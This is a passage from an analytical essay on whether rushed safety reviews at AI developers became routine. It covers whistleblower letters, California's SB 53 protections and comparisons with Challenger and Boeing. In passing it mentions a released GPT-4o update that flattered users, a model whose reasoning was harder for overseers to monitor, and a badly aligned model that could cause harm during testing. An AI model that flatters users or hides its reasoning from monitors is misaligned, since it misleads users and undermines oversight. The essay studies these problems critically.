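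The last request was the hardest for a company to accept because it would let an employee decide when the other routes had failed, and a mistaken employee could publish something useful to a competitor or an attacker. The signatories partly addressed this by agreeing that people should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed. OpenAI replied that it already had ways for employees to raise concerns, including an anonymous integrity hotline. But a hotline run by the company does not provide the independent recipient the signatories wanted.

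Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was sceptical of the group's wider claims, noting that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the Times was about the Bing test, which Microsoft denied. The objection was reasonable at the time. Microsoft later withdrew its denial, so the complaint held up, but it is still weak evidence that the whole company was reckless.

Saunders gave the Senate more detail on 17 September 2024. He credited OpenAI with pioneering some tests for dangerous capabilities but said it had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" and might miss such capabilities in future models. He also said that, for long periods, he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen GPT-4. He did not name any launch whose tests had been too short, so his testimony supports the later reports of compressed reviews only in general terms.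 However, he gave it publicly, under his own name, to people who could question him.

Campbell's 2026 testimony about the Indian test is also somewhat easier to believe because she conceded a point to OpenAI. Under cross-examination by the company's lawyers, she said that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI.

### Legal protection for whistleblowers

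In August 2024, Saunders and Kokotajlo also urged California's leaders to pass SB 1047 in their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*. The bill would have protected employees who warned the state's attorney general about an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They cited the threat to their equity and the Indian test, which they called a "direct violation of OpenAI's internal safety procedures". They also said OpenAI had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

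SB 53 includes a narrower version of this protection. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to their officers and directors every quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees if they win.

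The law's protection depends on the kind of failure an employee reports. An employee who reports that one of the largest developers skipped a review required by its own framework is reporting a breach of the law. A missing transparency report on launch day is also a breach. Employees have most often complained that reviews were too short, and the law protects this complaint least because a short review usually breaks no rule. An employee who thinks a week was too short for the tests would have to show reasonable cause to believe that the haste had created a specific and substantial danger, which is difficult when the tests have found nothing.

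The special protection also covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who noticed an unapproved trial would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. Neither law clearly protects going to a newspaper, which is how the public learned about most of the cases before 2026.

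### Employees who said nothing in public

Most people at these companies have never commented publicly on a safety review. Some presumably think the reviews are good enough. Others may be afraid to speak, and a large number work on something else and don't know how long the tests took. Some critics may stay because they expect to do more good inside. Brundage encouraged this, writing that people who work on products or capabilities can use their influence to make them safer.

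No public staff survey appears to separate these groups, and the closest substitutes address other questions. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI at 5%, but the survey covered the whole field and did not ask about release reviews. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. That is too many people to dismiss as a disgruntled fringe, but someone could sign the letter while believing that their own employer tests its models properly.

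Employees who talk to reporters are not a representative sample. Suppose 40 people work on a review and four of them think it was much too short. If those four are nine times as likely as their colleagues to talk to a reporter, half of the reporter's sources will be critics, although critics are only a tenth of the staff. Fear can bias the sample in the other direction. If 30 of the 40 are unhappy but only one in ten of them dares to talk, the reporter will hear from three critics and may conclude that the problem is small.

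Former employees have biases. Some joined competitors, as Leike did when he went to Anthropic, and others now campaign for regulation or work on independent audits. Several of the 2024 critics had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI, so they may have been quicker than their colleagues to see recklessness. These biases don't make their factual claims false, but we should give more weight to what they saw, such as the number of days a test took, than to their impressions of what everyone else thought.

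The companies' defenders can be just as reluctant to be named, as the Preparedness representative was when he defended the GPT-4o week.

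## Did skipped or hurried review come to feel routine?

Some OpenAI staff complained that a single week was too short to test GPT-4o. Hurried review did happen again at the company, but these complaints are the main reason to doubt that it had come to feel routine. Before some well-known disasters, the people closest to a danger had stopped seeing it as one, a process the sociologist Diane Vaughan named the normalization of deviance after studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. There is good evidence that AI developers repeatedly departed from good practice, but little evidence that insiders had stopped noticing.

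### The O-rings on the space shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked past the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of its booster rockets. NASA had known for years that gas was eroding these seals. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reports erosion on 14 of the 24 earlier missions. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer warned that the seals might fail in the cold, but managers went ahead.

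A presidential commission described NASA as under severe schedule pressure, with managers who had broken its rules. Vaughan (2004) recalls in *Theorizing disaster* that she started from the same belief and chose the three most controversial apparent violations to study in depth. In the project's thirteenth month, she discovered that they had complied with NASA's rules. In 1985, for example, NASA had placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters after serious damage, and a manager then waived it before every remaining flight. The commission took "waive" to mean "ignore", but at NASA a waiver was a signed document recording that engineers had done an extra review and justified an exception.

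In her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan therefore called the launch a disastrous mistake rather than misconduct. She had traced the decisions about the boosters back to 1977 and found the same sequence repeating. Engineers saw damage after a flight and treated it as a possible danger. NASA then officially acknowledged the problem, reviewed the evidence, accepted the risk and flew the shuttle again. Engineers also tried fixes, such as a heat-resistant putty, which seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains.

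When NASA first accepted some erosion, it set a numerical limit, and the safe flight that followed made that limit a precedent. At the next review, engineers compared the new damage with what NASA had accepted last time, although the original design had allowed for no erosion. If NASA accepted 10% more damage at each review, the limit would double in about seven reviews without anyone having approved a doubling.

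Vaughan gives three reasons why nobody stopped this. The engineers' own analyses and the successful flights convinced them that the risk was acceptable. Managers and engineers had both learned to expect compromises between cost, schedule and safety. Information was also filtered as it moved up the organisation, so that thick packages of charts and day-long arguments at the lowest level of review had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes by the top level. She calls this "structural secrecy", because it obscured the seriousness of the problem without anyone having to conceal it.

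Most of the managers Vaughan studied did not think they were taking a forbidden risk. One said afterwards that erosion was "accepted and indeed expected", so NASA no longer treated it as an anomaly to resolve before the next flight. Times Higher Education quotes her conclusion that managers and engineers together had found a way to "carry on as if nothing was wrong".

The shuttle's experimental nature also mattered. *System Effects*, which compares Challenger with the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, points out that many parts had anomalies on every mission, so one more did not stand out. Columbia was lost after a piece of insulating foam hit its wing. Vaughan writes in *NASA Revisited* that debris had struck the shuttle on every mission, and that NASA had repeatedly called this an acceptable risk without a proper analysis.

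### Pressure on Boeing's safety staff

Researchers have since applied the idea to hospitals, oil rigs and airlines, though seldom with much data. Boeing is one of the better-measured cases. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after a faulty sensor caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to review new designs fully, so it relies on certain Boeing employees to do much of the safety work for it. An AI developer's safety testers are in a similar position, except that they don't represent a regulator.

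Boeing surveyed these employees in November 2016, at the height of its work to certify the MAX. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020), more than 520 people took part, and 39% of the FAA's representatives who responded said they had experienced undue pressure. Of those, 80% (about 31% of all the representatives who responded) had experienced it more than once. They mentioned heavy workloads, schedules and the confusion of having two roles. Boeing's chief executive at the time, Dennis Muilenburg, told Congress that 97% understood how to report such pressure, and said that competition never took priority over safety.

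The FAA found something similar after the crashes. Levin's *Boeing employees' safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* reported that 35% of the Boeing employees the agency asked in 2021 raised concerns about conflicts of interest or a lack of independence. But this was only 11 of 32 people, from a group of about 1,400 (Aviación al Día, 2021). Even if the FAA had chosen them at random, the true share could have been anywhere from about a fifth to a half. Boeing told Stars and Stripes (2021) that it had reminded managers to respect the unit's independence and supported a further survey.

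These surveys measure whether staff felt pressure, not whether it came to feel normal. The 39% who reported undue pressure had noticed that something was wrong, so if anything, it had not become normal for them. The other 61% are harder to interpret because some may have felt no pressure and others may have stopped noticing it.

Boeing researchers Xu, Gardner and colleagues (2024) ran into the same difficulty in *Reduction of Normalization of Deviation (NoD) Using a Socio-Technical Systems Approach*, a study of landings outside the recommended part of the runway at one airline. They predicted that crews would perceive less risk after each landing that ended safely, and would then land outside the zone more often. The landing records fitted the prediction, but the researchers had no data on what the crews perceived. They also cite a business jet that crashed in 2014 after its pilots skipped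 a check of the flight controls. The pilots had failed to complete that check before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs. This is strong evidence of a habit, but it doesn't show whether the pilots still thought of skipping the check as breaking a rule.

### Objections to the idea

The harshest criticism is that Vaughan excuses people who made choices. Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, objects that "mistake" is the wrong word for a decision to overrule engineers who had opposed the launch. He also cites earlier choices by NASA, which by his account picked the booster design that ranked lowest of four on engineering, cut spending on safety tests and did not tell the astronauts about the seals. If culture had determined the outcome, he argues, nobody could be responsible for it. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who had opposed the launch most vigorously, complained more mildly,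 "You make us sound like puppets," after reading Vaughan's draft.

Allinson is right that following the rules doesn't excuse a decision, especially when the people deciding can see that the rules are failing. But Vaughan can also be right about how the managers saw the risk. Their belief that the launch was safe explains why they approved it, and we can still blame them for believing it on such poor evidence.

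A second problem is that the idea is easy to apply but hard to test. Sedlar and colleagues reviewed 33 studies and found no agreed overall theory and very little new data. Most of the studies either discussed concepts or reinterpreted accident reports. Investigators who know that a disaster happened will look for earlier warnings and usually find some. To test the theory properly, researchers would also need to study organisations that bent their standards for years without an accident, and others that did so and then corrected themselves.

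Researchers also use the term in two ways. Sedlar and colleagues describe people who repeatedly depart from standard procedures without bad consequences, like the pilots who skipped their checks. Vaughan describes managers who followed the procedures while the standard they applied changed. The Indian test would be the first kind of departure, whereas OpenAI's shorter reviews mostly broke no written rule.

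Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI developers now have all the conditions that came before earlier disasters: pressure to release, reassurance from past success, poor flow of safety information and weak independent oversight. They acknowledge that this does not prove normalization is happening, since we would expect staff departures and revised safety policies both from normalization and from organisations that are learning under difficult conditions.

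### Five tests

To go further, we need to look at particular reviews. The five tests here are new, not Vaughan's, though they follow from her account of the O-rings:

1. People knew of a standard for the review.
2. The review departed from it.
3. Nothing visibly went wrong, and people took this as a sign that the departure was safe.
4. A later review had a lower standard.
5. Insiders no longer saw a departure.

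One careless week could meet the first two conditions. Normalization also requires that people drew the wrong lesson from that week and changed what they considered acceptable.

| Test | GPT-4 in India | GPT-4o | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known standard | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Departure from it | Met | Met | Met | Unknown |
| Harmless outcome read as reassurance | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
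| Lowered standard next time | Not met | Met | Unknown | Not met |
| Insiders no longer saw a departure | Unknown | Not met | Not met | Unknown |

The joint safety board was supposed to review the Indian test, although the Bing team may not have realised that this requirement applied to a small trial. The requirement doesn't seem to have weakened afterwards, since Mira Murati made sure that the board reviewed a later model. The people known to have objected worked at OpenAI, so we can't tell how Microsoft's staff saw the test.

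GPT-4o had no written minimum testing time, so the standard was what staff thought a proper review required, and some of them thought a week was too short. Testing of o3 was even shorter, which is enough to conclude that the standard had dropped, although outsiders know little about OpenAI's own testing of the models in between.

The complaint about o3 shows that people remembered an older standard. The sources said such evaluations would normally take "several months", according to TechBriefly's (2025) summary of the Financial Times report. It is unclear what happened next, because OpenAI hasn't published how long its own staff had to test GPT-5.

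The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro is the closest match to Vaughan's finding about the waivers. Outsiders thought Google had broken its promise to publish a model card, but Google considered the model still "experimental" and so not yet in need of one. The promise had no deadline, so it's unclear whether Google broke it. We also don't know whether Google's staff ever thought a card was due on release day, and they could only have stopped thinking so if they once did. Google published its later cards more promptly, so the standard did not drop.

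No episode clearly meets the third test, which is the biggest gap in the case for normalization. The nearest thing to evidence is Daniel Kokotajlo's claim that the joint board took no action after learning of the Indian test. This would meet the third test if the board had reasoned that the Indian test did little harm and so the next step was safe, but Kokotajlo doesn't give the board's reasons.

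### The case for normalization

The best argument that hurried review came to feel routine is that OpenAI repeated it after its own staff had said it should not. After GPT-4o, the Preparedness team's reaction was "Let's not do it again." Less than a year later, testers described an even shorter review. The regret may have been less firm than it sounded, or the people who felt it may not have controlled the schedule.

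Rosie Campbell's worry that the Indian test set a bad precedent also fits Vaughan's theory closely, because NASA's limit moved through precedent. But her worry is a prediction, and to confirm it we would need evidence that someone at Microsoft or OpenAI justified a later shortcut by pointing out that the Indian test had turned out fine. Murati's account comes closest. She says Sam Altman told her a later model could skip the board, but that he cited the company's lawyers, not the earlier test.

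OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 despite some testers' vague unease. The people with doubts had to make the case for stopping, as they did at NASA on the eve of the Challenger launch. NASA expected engineers to prove that the cold was dangerous, and they did not have enough data to do so.

### The case against

Many of OpenAI's staff did not accept short reviews as normal. They complained to their managers, to reporters and eventually in public. Engineers on NASA's shuttle program also complained, so objections alone don't rule out normalization. But Vaughan found that until the night before the Challenger launch, even Boisjoly had agreed that the boosters were an acceptable risk, and that night he objected to launching in unusually cold weather. OpenAI's testers objected to the short review itself, which suggests that they had never agreed with their managers that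 such a review was acceptable.

OpenAI's known critics may be unrepresentative, as the engineers who testified about Challenger were. The commission that investigated the accident heard from the seven working engineers who had opposed the launch and from none of those who had supported it, which made the split between engineers and managers look clearer than it was. Some OpenAI staff who never spoke may likewise have thought a week was ordinary.

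Murati's insistence on a review is good evidence that at least one senior executive still thought the joint board was necessary. The delay of GPT-6 Astra and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra suggest that by 2026 OpenAI would act on a bad result. But these decisions are weaker evidence against normalization than they seem, because NASA also delayed launches often. It had postponed Challenger's last flight three times, and the engineers who opposed that launch had earlier obtained a two-month delay. NASA stopped for problems it considered serious, but it did not consider O-ring erosion one of them.

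There may be a similar division at OpenAI. Astra's hacking ability delayed its release, but the fact that its reasoning was harder to monitor did not. OpenAI openly called the monitoring problem serious, so at that point it had not come to see the problem as normal. It would be more worrying if a later model were even harder to monitor and OpenAI accepted it because it was only slightly worse than Astra.

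### Other explanations

Leaders may have deliberately accepted a shorter review in order to launch early. This explanation fits GPT-4o well, because the fallback plan shows that leaders knew about the problem and planned around it. It also fits Bard, which Google launched against its reviewers' advice. It fits the Indian test less well, since carelessness could explain that just as easily.

The distinction affects which remedies would work. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan argues that penalties do little to deter people who see their conduct as normal, because they don't think they are doing anything that deserves punishment. If leaders are instead weighing costs and benefits, a large enough fine should change their decision.

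The Indian test and the GPT-4o launch both came while the companies were still working out how to review their models. Some experts doubt that a review just before launch is the right method. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) calls such testing an inadequate framework for managing AI risk. After the Hugging Face breach, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing firm Apollo Research, similarly argued that a capable, badly aligned model would do harm during training or testing, before any launch.

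Learning could explain why Google's model cards became more punctual and why OpenAI gave METR longer with GPT-5. It explains o3 less well, because OpenAI had more experience by then but gave its testers less time. Normalization can also happen with new technology, as it did with the space shuttle, which was experimental and whose engineers were still learning as it flew.

Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to tell learning from normalization. Companies that are learning should change their safety policies after new safety findings, while those that are normalizing should loosen them after competitive events. The changes so far are mixed. After the flattering update, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, which looks like learning. OpenAI's clause about rivals' risky models and Anthropic's retreat from its pledge to pause look more like normalization.

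The method will be hard to use. Several companies now release models every few weeks, so almost any revision will come soon after a competitive event. A company may also loosen a rule because it has learned from experience that the rule was bad.

**Better automated tests** are surely part of the explanation. If computers can do in two days what took people two months, a shorter review may be just as good, and there is no deviance to normalize. OpenAI gave this explanation for o3, though it would be more convincing if the testers had agreed with it. It also doesn't explain the time pressure on GPT-4o's testers. NASA's engineers had sincere technical reasons for each decision too, so a good argument for a shorter review doesn't rule out drift.

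Staff may have accepted competition they disliked. People can see that a review is too short and carry on because they think they can't change it. After the Challenger disaster, one engineer told investigators that he should have done everything he could to stop the launch, but "I'm not of that grade structure". The Boeing employees who reported undue pressure may have felt much the same.

This seems the best explanation for most of the testers, who complained, finished the work and in some cases left. It also fits the outside testers. Some of them told reporters in July 2026 that they were getting days with a model instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side." That gives outside testers a reason to accept a short deadline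 even if they don't think it is enough.

Competition also affects written safety policies. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose safety frameworks consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. GovAI notes that comparing a model with a baseline is often appropriate, since it measures how much risk the model adds. But if every company uses its competitors' latest models as the baseline, the total risk can rise through small steps that each look acceptable. NASA's erosion limit moved in the same way, but within a single agency. The AI industry's total risk could rise like this even if everyone involved disliked it.

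These explanations can apply to different people in the same week. The executives may have chosen the date deliberately, the testers may have resented it, and a product manager who had never seen a longer review may have found it normal. Normalization seems most likely among people like the product manager, especially new employees who learn what is normal from the most recent launch. They are also the least likely to complain to a reporter, because they have no longer review to compare it with.

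### How much can release cadence explain?

Counting rushed reviews can't establish that they came to feel routine, because they can become more common without anyone's attitude changing. If one release in ten gets a rushed review, a company that grows from four releases a year to twelve will go from rushing one about every two and a half years to rushing more than one a year. Outsiders would see the problem getting worse, although the company was no more careless than before.

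Frequent releases also make rushed reviews more likely. A NASA manager told Vaughan that the trouble before Challenger was the rising launch rate: "We were just getting buried under all this stuff." His team worked overtime to finish the required procedures before each flight, so they had less time to think about the results. David Robinson made much the same complaint about OpenAI's launches.

The effect on learning may be more important. NASA recovered its boosters after a flight, so engineers could inspect the seals before the next launch. The harms of an AI model may take much longer to appear. Adam Raine died eleven months after GPT-4o's launch, and by then OpenAI had released several newer models. When releases are two or three months apart, a company may approve three or four more models, each of which may look like another success, before it learns that the first one did serious harm.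 This would falsely reassure even people who were paying attention.

Frequent releases only partly explain the skipped and hurried reviews. The test in India happened when OpenAI was releasing major models much less often, and Google later published its model cards on time despite frequent releases. Leaders also choose how often to release models, so a crowded schedule partly reflects their priorities. It helps explain why testers had so little time, but is a weaker explanation for why nobody postponed the release.
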